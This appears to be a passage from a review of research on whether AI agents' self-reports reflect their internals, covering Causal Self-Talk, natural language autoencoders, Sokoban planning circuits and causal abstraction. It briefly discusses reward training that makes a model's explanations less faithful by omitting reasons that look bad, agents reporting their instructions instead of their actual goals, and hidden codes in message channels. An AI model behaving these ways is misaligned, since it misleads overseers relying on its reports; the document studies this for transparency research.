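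Researchers at Anthropic later applied reconstruction to language models, at a far larger scale. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trained one copy of a model to describe the activations of one layer in ordinary text, and another copy to rebuild them from the text alone. The rebuilt activations captured 60% to 80% of the original variance. To check whether the descriptions were connected to behaviour, the researchers rewrote a description in which the model planned to end a rhyme with "rabbit" so that it was about a mouse, then pushed the model's activation in the direction of the edit. This changed the rhyme about half the time.

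Unlike Causal Self-Talk, this method has no labels that specify what the text should say. The objective alone doesn't require the text to be readable, so the researchers started from a model trained to write summaries and penalised it for moving away from that style. Some of the resulting descriptions contained false details about the text the model was reading. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that such errors are to be expected from reconstruction. Suppose a description says that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The part about "sorry" may be enough to rebuild the activation, in which case the score would be the same even if the claim about softening bad news were false or missing.

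Text can also help reconstruction by quoting the source instead of describing the activations. In one experiment in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the describing model received activations from 12 consecutive positions, and its descriptions quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the source text, up from 2.8. A network that received only the last 12 tokens, with no description, could explain 64% of the variance. This is a reason to keep the labels when training an agent to report its beliefs, even where reconstruction works well.

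### The DaxDucks experiment

DaxDucks takes place in a simulated 3D building whose five rooms have walls of different colours. The agent receives a first-person image and a line of text, such as "Collect a gavagai." A duck's name appears in the text only when the duck is in the centre of the agent's view. Touching any duck ends the trial, but only the right one earns a reward, so bumping into ducks at random is a poor strategy.

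Roy and colleagues trained a fairly standard agent on this task, with 4,096 copies gathering experience in parallel. After 12 to 48 hours, it reached a return of about 200 per 5,000-step episode, or roughly one correct duck every 25 steps. The versions with and without Causal Self-Talk earned similarly high returns.

The messages came in two forms. The one-hot form had a list of four digits for each of the four names, with a 1 for the room assigned to that name and 0 for the others. The language form was a sentence about only the requested duck, such as "The dax is in the blue room."

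For all three objectives, the researchers used only $t' = 0$, so the listener always had the memory state from the start of the episode. In the reward version, a reset happened with probability 0.03 at each step, or about three times in every four 25-step trials. This was often enough that an agent unable to use its messages would lose a good deal of reward. In the reconstruction version, the researchers simulated a reset at every step of the recorded experience. In the distillation version, they cut recordings into blocks averaging about 33 steps and compared the two policies up to the end of each block, weighting all steps equally.

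### What the messages changed

The agents trained with Causal Self-Talk scored about as well on correlational faithfulness as those with ordinary or re-routed decoders. When nobody interfered, all of them tended to go where they reported the requested duck was.

A good score of this kind can have very different causes. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example. Two agents had to find a pill at one end of a T-shaped maze, where the floor was always sand when the pill was on the left and grass when it was on the right. Both agents solved the task, but one had trained only on mazes with this pattern, while the other had trained on all four combinations of floor and pill location. An observer could not tell under the usual conditions whether an agent was following the pill or the floor. The difference became clear once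 the researchers moved the pill or changed the floor independently.

In DaxDucks, inserting messages that named a random room separated the methods in the same way. The ordinary decoder could do no better than chance, and the re-routed decoder scored only slightly above chance, as expected if reward had taught the agent to ignore the report. With one-hot messages, all three versions of Causal Self-Talk raised the score substantially. Each result is an average over up to ten training runs.

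Messages in language worked less well than one-hot messages. The effect was strongest for the reward version and moderate for distillation, while reconstruction either disrupted task learning or failed to make the agent follow the messages. Roy and colleagues suggest that the one-hot form may do better because it covers all four ducks. After a reset, a one-hot message can guide the agent in this trial and probably in the next few. A sentence about the dax is of little use once the next instruction is for a kleeg, so the agent has less reward to gain from following it.

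The researchers also tested whether a person could steer the agent by inserting true information. They first measured the agent's reward when the names changed places at random on every trial, which made its memory of them useless, and when the names never moved. An agent with no information enters 2.5 rooms on average to reach the right duck, while one that knows the location enters only one. The researchers then reshuffled the names on every trial again, but inserted a message with the correct locations at the start of each. Agents trained with Causal Self-Talk could use these messages to earn more reward, and the reward version did so best.

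The steering test is useful because it measures something other than obedience. An agent could go to the named room and still fail to collect the duck, for instance if the reset had disrupted its ability to navigate. However, constant reshuffling was a favourable setting. The messages came with a reset to $m_0$, which erased little of value because old locations were already useless. An agent that nobody can reset would be a different case.

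### A description or a command?

The causal test closely resembles the training. In both, the agent starts from $m_0$, receives a message and has to act on it. A high score therefore shows that the training worked, but not that the agent already had an accurate description of itself for the method to uncover. An ordinary decoder only reads the agent's internal state, whereas Causal Self-Talk changes the agent so that the messages control what it does.

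The test also does not establish what the agent relies on when its memory is intact. In normal operation the agent has both $m_t$ and $z_t$, so the argument for ignoring a redundant message still applies. A good score after a reset shows that the agent can act on a report, but an agent that walked into the blue room five minutes ago and was not reset may have used only its memory.

Replacing a message while keeping the listener's state the same avoids the reset. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) did this in a two-agent game in which the receiver could learn the target only from the sender. Over 600,000 decisions, the receiver was right 99.9% of the time with the true message and 50% of the time with none, and swapping the message changed its probability of choosing an action by 0.998 on average. The receiver had no memory of its own that could compete with the message, so the result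 is little evidence of how an agent with both would behave. For DaxDucks, the corresponding test would insert "red room" while the agent still remembered seeing the duck in the blue one. It is not obvious that the agent should follow the message, since a sensible agent with good evidence against it would at least hesitate.

A reasonable defence of the method is that people will deploy the trained agent, so if its reports match its normal behaviour and editing them changes that behaviour, it matters little how the agent came to be that way. Distillation is the easiest version to defend this way because its target is the agent's own policy. The messages help only if they let the listener do what the agent was going to do anyway. The reward version has no such target, so a listener that found a different and better route to the duck would satisfy it equally well.

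The defence does not help anyone who wants to explain an existing agent, because the training may change what they are trying to explain. *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) gives a clear example, using much the same idea as Causal Self-Talk in language models. The model reads a question and writes out its reasoning, then has to answer from the reasoning alone, without the question. Before training, when the model was given a list of numbers to add, it copied out the list and gave a wrong total. After training, it added the numbers one at a time. Corrupting the written steps also damaged its answers more than it did those of a model that could still see the question. The text became a better guide to how the model reached its answers partly because training changed how it reached them.

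Restricting what the model could see lowered its scores more on some tasks than on others. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model scored 57.1%, against 63.3% for the version that could reread the question. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the gap was larger, at 55.5% against 68.7%. The returns in DaxDucks may therefore have been equal partly because the message there has to contain so little.

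Even equal performance doesn't mean that the computation stayed the same. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained networks to classify handwritten digits, small photographs or film reviews and, at the same time, to predict the activations of some of their own layers. The loss had two parts,

$$\mathcal{L} = w_c L_c + \frac{w_s}{n}\,(\hat{a} - a)^2$$

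where $L_c$ is the loss for classification, $a$ stands for the $n$ activations, $\hat{a}$ for the network's prediction of them, and the weights $w_c$ and $w_s$ set the balance. Training could reduce the second part by improving the prediction $\hat a$ or by changing the activations $a$ so that they were easier to predict.

Self-prediction seems to have both simplified the networks and interfered with the main task. On the digits, the networks became simpler by two measures, the spread of the weights in the last layer and an estimate of how many parameters the network effectively uses. The effect on the second measure grew as the researchers put more weight on self-prediction. Accuracy hardly changed in most cases, so performance alone would not have revealed the simplification. In the two smallest network sizes, heavy weight on self-prediction ruined learning of the main task.

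The reconstruction loss in Causal Self-Talk has the same structure. Unless the researchers block training signals through the target $m_{t+1}$, the network can lower the loss by keeping less in memory, because a memory that contains only what the message contains is easy to reconstruct. This might be one reason reconstruction disrupted learning with language messages, although Roy and colleagues did not test it. The other objectives do not directly push the agent to simplify its memory.

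Roy and colleagues propose two changes that might limit the interference. One is to fine-tune a finished agent, and the other is to update only the function $f$ that combines messages with memory. Fine-tuning would also allow a before-and-after comparison, which could show how much of the original behaviour survives. The autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoid the interference because only the describing and rebuilding copies are trained, which leaves the model they describe unchanged. However, that model is not trained to act on the descriptions.

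A self-model could also make predictions about its own network that someone can check. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) proposes that a network learn to predict how its function would change if part of its structure changed, by training on the results of such changes. When an agent goes to the room named in an inserted message, it makes no comparable prediction that could be right or wrong.

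### When a truthful message earns less

In DaxDucks, the true message is also the helpful one, because a listener without memory does best by learning where the duck is and going there. Roy and colleagues warn that the success of the reward version may depend on this.

With a small change to the task, the most accurate message would no longer earn the most reward. Suppose the duck is in the red room with probability 0.6 and in the blue room with probability 0.4, collecting it gives a reward of 1, and entering the red room carries a penalty of 0.5. Going to the red room then yields 0.1 on average and going to the blue room yields 0.4. If the message can name only one room, "red" is more accurate, but a listener that goes to the named room earns more on average if the message is "blue". Training on labels would push the message towards "red", while any reward signal that reached the decoder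 would push it towards "blue".

The listener might instead learn to respond to "red" by going to the blue room. The message would still be accurate, but the agent would fail the causal test, which assumes that an agent will go to the room where it believes the duck is. In a task like this, sensible behaviour could lead to a low score.

Research on communicating agents gives reasons to take both possibilities seriously. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) found that when agents start with natural language and then train on reward without constraints, their messages drift away from the original meanings. Rewarding fluency helped a little but did not preserve meaning, and tying messages to images worked better. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020), the word "tree" sometimes came to refer to the ground. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023)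 describes pragmatic drift, in which speaker and listener adapt to each other until the listener interprets a message differently from how a person would. In Causal Self-Talk, the speaker and listener share a network and train together, so they could easily adapt to each other in the same way.

In DaxDucks, the labels work against drift by continuing to train the decoder to use "blue" for the blue room, and the causal test would reveal a listener that interprets the word differently. Neither safeguard is available everywhere. Outside a simulator, labels may be scarce or missing, and Roy and colleagues leave open how well the method would work in situations where the self-model has had no supervision.

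Language models trained on reward often have no labels for their written reasoning. To save computation, *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) splits a model's reasoning into chunks and clears the context between them, leaving only the question and a short piece of text from the previous chunk. That text only has to help the model continue. The reward itself can also work against readability. According to *Truthful or Fabricated?*, training on preferences can make a model's explanations less faithful, because the reward model judges whether an explanation is appropriate as well as whether the response is good. A model can then earn more reward by leaving out a reason that would look bad.

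A language channel also has more room for hidden content than a one-hot message does, because a speaker and listener could learn to encode information in the choice between sentences with the same meaning. Viteri and colleagues looked for such private codes by giving their model's reasoning to other models, including the much weaker GPT-2. The reasoning still helped those models, which suggests that most of its content was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

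### Beliefs, goals and plans

"The agent believed the dax was in the blue room" only partly answers "Why did you do that?" The agent also wanted the dax and had some way of getting to the blue room. Roy and colleagues tested only reports of beliefs. In their task, the instruction stated the goal, and the plan was little more than a destination.

This makes it difficult to say whether the agent treats an inserted message as a belief or as an order. The effect of a belief should depend on the agent's goal, while an order to go to the blue room would have the same effect under any goal. The sentence "The dax is in the blue room" is always about the requested duck, so the agent could ignore every word except the colour and still do well. The one-hot message is better evidence for belief because it lists a room for each of the four ducks, and the agent has to pick out the entry that matches its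 instruction. An even better test would give the agent a different goal, such as avoiding the dax, and check whether the same message now sends it elsewhere. Šekrst and Geld raise the same difficulty about edited descriptions of language models. If an edit changes a model's choice, the edited state matters to the choice, but it could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or simply a tendency towards one output.

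In practice, an agent's choices can also fail to follow from its beliefs. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studied agents in a small grid world and found that they often acted poorly even when they had the relevant information. The agents revised their choice of action as they reasoned, but changes in whether their stated beliefs were correct accounted for only a small fraction of these revisions. For agents like these, even a perfectly faithful report of beliefs would not explain most of the revisions.

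Roy and colleagues expect that their method could extend to goals and plans "given the right training data". Such data may not be hard to find for plans, since a recording shows which room the agent visited next, and that could serve as the label for a report of where it was heading. Goals are harder to label because the simulator tracks where every duck is but not what the agent is trying to achieve. The instruction is the natural substitute, and it would probably be adequate in DaxDucks. But if an agent had learned to pursue something other than its instructions, training on these labels would teach it to report the instructions instead of its actual goal.

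## Tracing an agent's actions to mechanisms inside its network

An agent that has learned to report its instructions instead of its actual goal could pass many tests of its reports. Mechanistic attribution avoids this problem by looking for the cause of an action inside the network.

Some of the most detailed work of this kind concerns networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The whole board is visible and every move has a predictable outcome, so the agent doesn't need beliefs about anything hidden, but it can usefully keep a plan in memory. Sokoban is therefore easier to analyse than DaxDucks, but it bears on a part of "Why did you do that?" that Roy and colleagues did not test.

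### A network that benefits from waiting

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) studies a recurrent network called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). The network is model-free, meaning it has no built-in simulator of the game or procedure for searching through moves. Its memory has three layers, each laid out like the 8-by-8 board, with 32 numbers for every square. The network updates this memory three times before each move, in rounds called ticks. After 250 million steps of training, it solved 97.3% of new levels.

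The network's behaviour already suggested planning, because it solves more of the difficult levels if researchers make it stand still for a few steps at the start. But the extra computation could help for reasons other than planning. Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning only if it forms sequences of possible future actions and evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and if these sequences influence what it does.

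To look for planning, they first probed the agent's memory for concepts that a planner would need. They then watched how those concepts changed while the agent worked on a level. Finally, they altered the concepts to test whether the agent's behaviour depended on them.

### Finding the plan

The researchers guessed that the network plans square by square, using two concepts. "Agent approach direction" describes how the agent will next step onto a square, and "box push direction" describes which way it will next push a box off that square. Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. If the agent is going to push a box two squares to the right, box push direction is "right" for both the box's square and the one after it. These values depend on what the agent does later in the episode, so the researchers recorded whole episodes and labelled the squares afterwards.

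They trained linear probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. Each probe had 160 parameters and received only the 32 numbers for one square. For comparison, they trained the same kind of probe on the contents of that square on the board. Accuracy would be misleading because a probe that always answered "never" would be right for about nine squares in ten. They instead used the F1 score, which is high only if a probe finds most of the squares with a given direction and is usually right when it names one.

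For the four box push directions, probes on the second layer's memory scored between 0.91 and 0.93, and probes on the board scored between 0 and 0.31. This comparison favors the memory, because one square of the board contains very little information. When the probes received a 3-by-3 patch, the board scores rose to between 0.40 and 0.42. The memory scores hardly changed, at 0.93 to 0.94, so the network seems to store the plan for each square at that square's own position.

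The probes' simplicity matters because a powerful enough decoder could work out the agent's whole route from the starting board, without using the agent's memory. The board determines everything that will happen, since the trained agent always takes its highest-scoring action and the game has no randomness. A probe with 160 parameters can't solve Sokoban, so the network must already have done most of the computation.

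The same method can also rule out a hypothesis, such as that an agent plans by storing a list of moves ("left, left, up, right"). To test this, Bush and colleagues trained probes on an entire layer to predict the agent's action up to ten steps ahead. These probes had 64 times as many parameters but did only slightly better than probes on the board. The network apparently stores where things will go rather than a list of moves.

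### Watching the plan form

The decoded directions, drawn as arrows on the board, tended to form connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew over successive ticks, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at once. Some early routes were impossible. In one level, the first plan was to push a box down a short corridor, which would have cut the agent off from another box. A few ticks later, the arrows showed a longer route that avoided the corridor.

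The plans also improved with time. During five forced steps of waiting (15 network ticks), the decoded directions increasingly matched the agent's later behaviour. In another test, the agent started beside a box that it could push straight onto a target, but doing so would block a corridor with another box at its far end. When the corridor was 2 squares long, the agent solved at least half of the levels without waiting. When it was 14 squares long, the agent needed three steps of waiting to solve at least half. This would be expected if the plan has to extend backward along the corridor before it can affect the first move.

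The network usually found a new route when Bush and colleagues added a wall across its planned one. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, it only sometimes switched to the new route, which is harder to explain. They suggest that the network may treat some routes as finished and stop searching for better ones.

### Changing the plan

A probe gives each direction $k$ a score by multiplying the 32 numbers at a square, $g$, by 32 learned weights, $w_k$, and adding up the results. To make the network represent direction $k$ at that square, the researchers added those weights to its memory:

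$$g' = g + w_k$$

This automatically raises the probe's score for $k$ by $\lVert w_k \rVert^2$, so the test is whether the agent then acts on the new plan, not whether the probe's output changes.

The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long path to the boxes, and 200 in which it could push one box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short option. At every step, they added the vector for "never" to the squares of the short route. They also added a direction at the start of the long route until the agent had started along it. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent took the long route and still solved the level. As a control, they repeated this with random vectors of similar size.

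| Success rate | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, learned vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, learned vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did surprisingly well, and their success varied widely. Disturbing the squares of the short route is probably sometimes enough to make the agent avoid it. The evidence for box routes is therefore much stronger in layer 3, where the learned vectors led the random ones by more than 76 points, than in layer 1, where they led by about 25.

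Bush and colleagues also made 200 levels with a blocked-corridor trap, none of which the agent could solve without waiting. Adding a plan to enter the corridor, or to push the nearby box out of the way, led the agent to solve levels it otherwise failed. This result is harder to explain by disturbance, because random damage would rarely make an agent better at a puzzle.

As with the models that recommend flights, the best layer for reading information differed from the best layer for changing it. In a nine-layer version of the network, probes found box plans most accurately in layer 8, but changing the plan worked much better in layer 6.

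### The channels that hold the plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, analyzed a network of the same design and found a simpler description of the plan. They examined each channel of the network's memory separately. A channel is a grid of numbers, one for each square, and the network has 96 of them, 32 in each layer. In 20 channels, a high value at a square means the agent will push a box from there in a particular direction. Another 10 do the same for the agent's own movements, and 29 combine several directions. The researchers call these 59 the path channels. The other 37 mostly hold short-term information, such as the next move or the positions of the targets, though the researchers could not interpret 21 of them.

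Having several channels for each direction lets the network store two plans for one square. Short-term channels cover roughly the next 10 moves, and long-term channels cover moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead. Suppose the agent is going to push one box to the right across a square and later push another box down from the same square. The "down" plan stays in a long-term channel until the first push is over, then moves to a short-term one.

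To test whether the path channels carry the plan from step to step, the researchers erased the channels' stored values and let the network recompute them from the current board. The share of levels the network solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 other channels reduced that share by 10.5%. Because there are more path channels than other channels, the researchers also repeated the test on random sets of 37 path channels, which reduced the share by 41.3%. The larger effect of the path channels is therefore mostly due to what they store rather than their number.

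Next they used 10,000 recorded moves to test whether editing channels could change the agent's next action. Editing the box-movement channels worked 86.3% of the time, and editing the agent-movement channels worked 53.2% of the time. The agent-movement figure is lower because those channels affect the action only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test also included moves where it was.

Probes from the earlier studies scored 82.5% for box movement but only 20.7% for agent movement in the same test. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute this to probes giving weight to any channel that helps predict the agent's behaviour, including channels that merely correlate with the real plan. A probe that predicts behaviour well may therefore be ineffective for changing it.

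The highest score, 99.7%, came from channels that spread the next move across the whole board just before the output. Because these channels practically are the choice of action, finding them confirms the last step before the action but explains little about why the agent chose that move.

### How the network builds and abandons a plan

The researchers could read part of the planning procedure from the network's weights because single channels have a clear meaning. The network updates each square using kernels, small grids of weights that combine the values of neighbouring squares. Its first kernels detect the agent, boxes and targets and place the start of a route beside them. Others, which Taufeeque and colleagues call plan-extension kernels, lengthen the route one square at a time.

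If a corridor has five squares, with a box on the first and a target on the fifth, the agent has to push the box right from squares 1, 2, 3 and 4. The network first marks "right" on square 1, where the box starts, and on square 4, from which a push would reach the target. A forward kernel then copies "right" from square 1 to square 2, and a backward kernel copies it from square 4 to square 3, which joins the two parts of the route. Both kernels encode the fact that pushing a box right moves it one square to the right, so the network has learned part of a model of its environment.

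Other kernels let a route turn by copying activity from one direction's channel to another's. Their weights are smaller, so the plan tends to go straight until something blocks it. The network puts negative values in the path channels at walls and other obstacles, which stops the route from growing through them.

The same backward and forward kernels can also prune a bad route. They copy negative values as well as positive ones, so a negative value at a dead end spreads back along the route and weakens it. If two routes compete at a square, the short-term channels for different directions suppress each other, and the more active one wins. Another route may therefore replace one weakened by a dead end.

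Taufeeque and colleagues followed this process in a large level where a plan extending backward from the target reached a wall. When they made the negative values at the wall positive, the pruning stopped and the network planned a route straight through the wall. Across 512 levels, the same edit in the long-term channels prevented a neighbouring part of the plan from weakening 85.1% of the time, compared with 48.9% in the short-term channels. They think the rate is lower because negative values in short-term channels also serve other purposes, including selecting between competing directions.

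### What the circuit explains and what it leaves out

The network usually sends a box along the shortest route, and the circuit suggested that this is because shorter routes are normally completed first. Routes grow by about the same amount in each tick, and the first to connect suppresses its rivals. To distinguish this explanation from a preference for short routes, which an observer would naturally infer, the researchers started the network with two partly built plans, one for a route of 13 squares and one for a route of 7, each with two squares left. The network chose the longer route, whose final stretch arrived with more activity. When the researchers left three squares to complete on the longer route and two on the shorter one, the network chose the shorter one.

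Knowing the mechanism also helped the researchers repair a failure. The network trained on 10 by 10 boards, including the outer walls, and failed on a winding 40 by 40 level because its plans faded after 10 to 15 squares. Multiplying the kernels that update the memory by a constant kept the plans active for longer, and the network solved the level. The paper's main text gives this constant as 1.4, but its detailed account reports success with 1.2 and shows the plan going round in a loop at 1.4. The network's normal output stage fits only the original board size, so for these tests the researchers replaced it with a small probe that picks the action.

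The researchers found similar path channels and kernels in four more networks trained from different random starting points, so the mechanism is unlikely to be a quirk of one network. But they still can't explain when the agent switches from one box to another, or why small and apparently irrelevant changes to a level sometimes change its plan. The network's design also helped them greatly, because its memory has the same layout as the board. The DaxDucks agent's 512 memory units have no such arrangement.

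Roy and colleagues rejected taking networks apart by hand because it did not scale, but AI systems could do this work at scale. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) describes Station, an environment in which six AI agents do research together. Du and Chung gave Station the trained Sokoban network and asked whether the network forms internal plans, but withheld the answers and disabled web access. They had divided the study by Bush and colleagues into 11 findings, and Station recovered an average of 8.33 of them (75.8%) over three runs.

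The original paper may have been in the models' training data, but two other research systems built on some of the same models recovered at most 19.2% of its findings, so memory of the paper probably isn't the main explanation for Station's results. Station did best at finding suitable things to probe for. It was weaker at working out how the plan develops and at designing interventions, and it didn't discover that the network searches from both ends. The experiment suggests that AI can already automate much of the probing, while the steps that establish a cause remain harder. It adds no new evidence about the Sokoban network.

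### Foraging in a partly hidden world

The work on Sokoban doesn't show how well this kind of analysis works when the agent has to remember things it can't see. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, using ForageWorld, a simulated arena of 96 by 96 squares. The agent sees only the 9-by-11 area around it. It has to eat, drink, sleep and avoid predators, and it earns the most reward by keeping its health, food, water and energy above half. Its food is grazing cows, which run out locally, so it must leave a patch and return later. The main agent has a recurrent memory of 512 units.

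Trained agents explored a new arena in widening loops, then began returning to known food by direct routes. A regression also tested which features of a patch predicted the agent's choice 50 steps before it ate there. Agents favoured patches that they had visited more recently and where they had seen more cows and met fewer predators. These behavioural findings make it very plausible that the agents remember where things are, but they do not identify the memory that guided any particular choice.

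Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained linear decoders to predict the agent's past and future positions from its network's current memory. The decoders beat a simple baseline for positions up to 50 to 100 steps away in either direction, which the researchers take as support for long-range memory and planning. But the decoders could also predict future positions if the agent had no plan. An agent near the eastern edge can't go much further east, so knowing where it is now helps to predict where it will be later.

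The position information also depended on a training signal other than reward. The agent had an extra output for its position relative to its starting point, and training penalised the squared error of that output. The decoders could recover no position information from agents trained without this penalty, and those agents did worse in large arenas but not in small ones. The extra output works much like an ordinary decoder of the agent's beliefs, except that training it changed what the memory contained.

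| Claim about ForageWorld agents | Evidence |
|---|---|
| They explore first and later return to known food | Behaviour |
| They weigh food, predators and recency when choosing a patch | Behaviour, analysed by regression |
| Their memory contains past, present and future positions | Decoding |
| Recurrent memory helps them survive | Comparison with agents trained without it |
| Training to predict position helps in large arenas | Comparison with agents trained without it |

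The last two comparisons change the agent's design rather than its internal state at a given moment. They show what an agent needs during training to do well. In the main experiments, the researchers did not edit a trained agent's memory, so the evidence does not include the third step that Bush and colleagues took. A suitable test would shift the stored position 20 squares east and check whether the agent then misses a remembered food patch by about that distance.

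### Recovering a world model from choices

We can sometimes learn what an agent knows without inspecting its network. The main theorem of *General agents contain world models* states when an agent's choices are enough to recover a world model. Here, a world model means the environment's transition model, which we write as $P_{ss'}(a)$ instead of $T(s' \mid s,a)$.

The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can observe the state fully, and that the transition probabilities never change. At least two actions must be available, and every state must be reachable from every other. The agent receives a goal and follows a deterministic policy. A goal can be a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent.

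The proof works by giving the agent goals that it can achieve in either of two incompatible ways and observing which one it chooses. Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door with some unknown probability. The robot can achieve its goal either by having the door open on at most $k$ of 100 attempts or by having it open on more than $k$, and its first action commits it to one of these. A competent robot will choose the more likely option, so as $k$ increases it will switch from "more than $k$" to "at most $k$". The value of $k$ at which it switches is close to 100 times the probability that the door opens.

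With many such questions, one can estimate every transition probability, with an error of at most

$$\left|\hat P_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,\bigl(1-P_{ss'}(a)\bigr)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition with probability 0.5 and an agent with $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most 0.24 when $n = 11$, 0.075 when $n = 101$ and 0.024 when $n = 1001$. Long goals can compensate for a low success rate. An agent that achieved only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals with 1,001 subgoals would still reveal this probability to within 0.071. The bound is less informative for rare events, because an error that is small in absolute terms can be many times larger than the probability itself.

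A second theorem covers agents that optimize only the immediate result of their next action. Even if such an agent always chooses perfectly, its choices place no useful bounds on the transition probabilities, because it can pick the best action without estimating how likely that action is to work.

The first theorem doesn't apply to the Sokoban network, which has one fixed purpose and can't take new goals. Where the theorem does apply, it shows that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct a model of the world, but not that the agent uses a model when it acts. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem equally well. A recovered model also describes how the world changes, not which state the agent currently believes it is in. Explaining why the robot just pushed the door, as mechanistic attribution aims to do, still requires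 finding out what happened inside its network.

### When any network seems to fit any algorithm

To claim that a network carries out some algorithm, researchers need a map between the algorithm's variables and the network's internal states. They test the map by running the network on two inputs and copying the part of its state that supposedly holds a variable from one run into the other. If the output changes as the algorithm predicts, the test supports the map. Researchers call a successful match a causal abstraction.

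Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this test becomes meaningless if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. Under fairly weak conditions, such as different inputs producing different internal states, researchers can then match any network perfectly to any algorithm. When each input produces a distinct state, a sufficiently flexible map can itself do the computation that the researchers credit to the network. It can identify the input from that state, compute the algorithm's variable, and translate the result back into a state that makes the network give the desired output.

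They demonstrated this with language models whose weights were still random. These models can't complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the correct name, "Mary". With flexible maps, 100% of the interventions still came out as the algorithm predicted.

The usual reply is to restrict the map, most often by requiring it to be linear. Sutter and colleagues agree that this prevents the trivial matches. But it also assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is growing evidence that they don't always. The researchers see no principled way to choose a map that is strict enough to avoid false mechanisms but flexible enough to find real ones. They also found that as language models trained, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match. The complexity of the map an explanation requires might therefore itself be useful evidence.

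The Sokoban findings hold up fairly well against this objection. Bush and colleagues used linear probes on 32 numbers, and Taufeeque and colleagues mostly read single channels, so the map itself could compute very little. Taufeeque and colleagues also explain from the weights how one part of the plan produces the next, and they correctly predicted that the network would choose a longer route under unusual conditions. A map that merely fitted recorded behaviour would have given them no basis for that prediction. However, such strict methods may overlook anything the network stores in a more complicated form, possibly including some of what the 21 unexplained channels do.

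### Using a circuit to check a self-model

If researchers trained the Sokoban network to describe its plan, they could compare the description with the path channels. A description trained on recorded behaviour might correctly predict the agent's route but misdescribe its current plan. For example, the agent might report that it will push a box down and then right, and later do so, even though the path channels held a different route at the time of the report, which the network was about to drop.

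Editing the path channels would test where the report comes from. A report that describes the plan should change when the plan does. A self-model that had learned to infer a likely route from the board would keep reporting the same route. An ordinary decoder could pass this test because it reads the memory, but it would fail the reverse test, in which researchers edit the report and look for a change in the path channels. For an agent trained with Causal Self-Talk, the reverse test could also help distinguish a description from a command. If an edited report changes the next move but not the path channels, the agent is probably treating the report as an order rather than revising its plan.

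Circuits could be even more useful for checking the reasons an agent gives. "I chose this route because it was shorter" would fit nearly everything the Sokoban agent does, so no ordinary test of behaviour would count against it. But the experiment with the two half-built routes shows that this explanation would be wrong about the cause.

In DaxDucks, the same approach could test whether an agent with an intact memory relies on its report or on what it remembers, which the causal test leaves open. Researchers could change the stored location and the message separately and follow each change through to the action. Roy and colleagues tested reports only through the agent's behaviour, and the Sokoban networks in these studies produce no reports, so neither line of work makes this comparison. Anyone who attempts it will also need to allow for the account of the circuit being wrong or incomplete.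 For example, if an agent said that it had switched boxes to shorten its walk, researchers could not use the present account of the Sokoban network to confirm or refute this, because nobody has yet found the switching mechanism.

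## Self-models in agents that are never reset

Causal Self-Talk and the Sokoban experiments depend on episodes. In the experiment by Roy and colleagues, every memory replacement returned the agent to $m_0$, its memory state at the start of the episode. Bush and colleagues could label the squares of a Sokoban board only after an episode had ended. But a robot in an office building or a program that manages a company's servers might run for months without being reset.

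### What a memory wipe removes

Roy and colleagues list two limitations of always returning to $m_0$. Inserting a message effectively also requires erasing the agent's memory, and the message has to contain everything that matters for the agent's behaviour. Resetting does little harm in DaxDucks, where the agent needs to remember little besides the ducks' locations, but Roy and colleagues call it unrealistic for more complex environments.

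Suppose a robot has worked in the same building for six months. It knows where a parcel is, which corridor is crowded at noon, and that it has cleaned half of the kitchen. If an engineer wipes its memory and inserts "The parcel is in the blue room", the engineer can see whether the robot goes there. But because of the wipe, the robot may also take the crowded corridor and leave the kitchen half cleaned. The engineer has therefore tested a robot without a history instead of the one they wanted to explain.

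Frequent memory wipes during training could do more lasting damage. In the reward version of Causal Self-Talk, the agent lost its memory with probability 0.03 at each step. The chance of keeping it for 100 steps was $0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$, and for 200 steps about 0.002. Older information could affect the agent only if messages passed it along, and the messages covered only the ducks' locations. An agent trained this way for a long-running job would gain little from remembering anything else for long. DaxDucks could not reveal this problem because it contained almost nothing else worth remembering.

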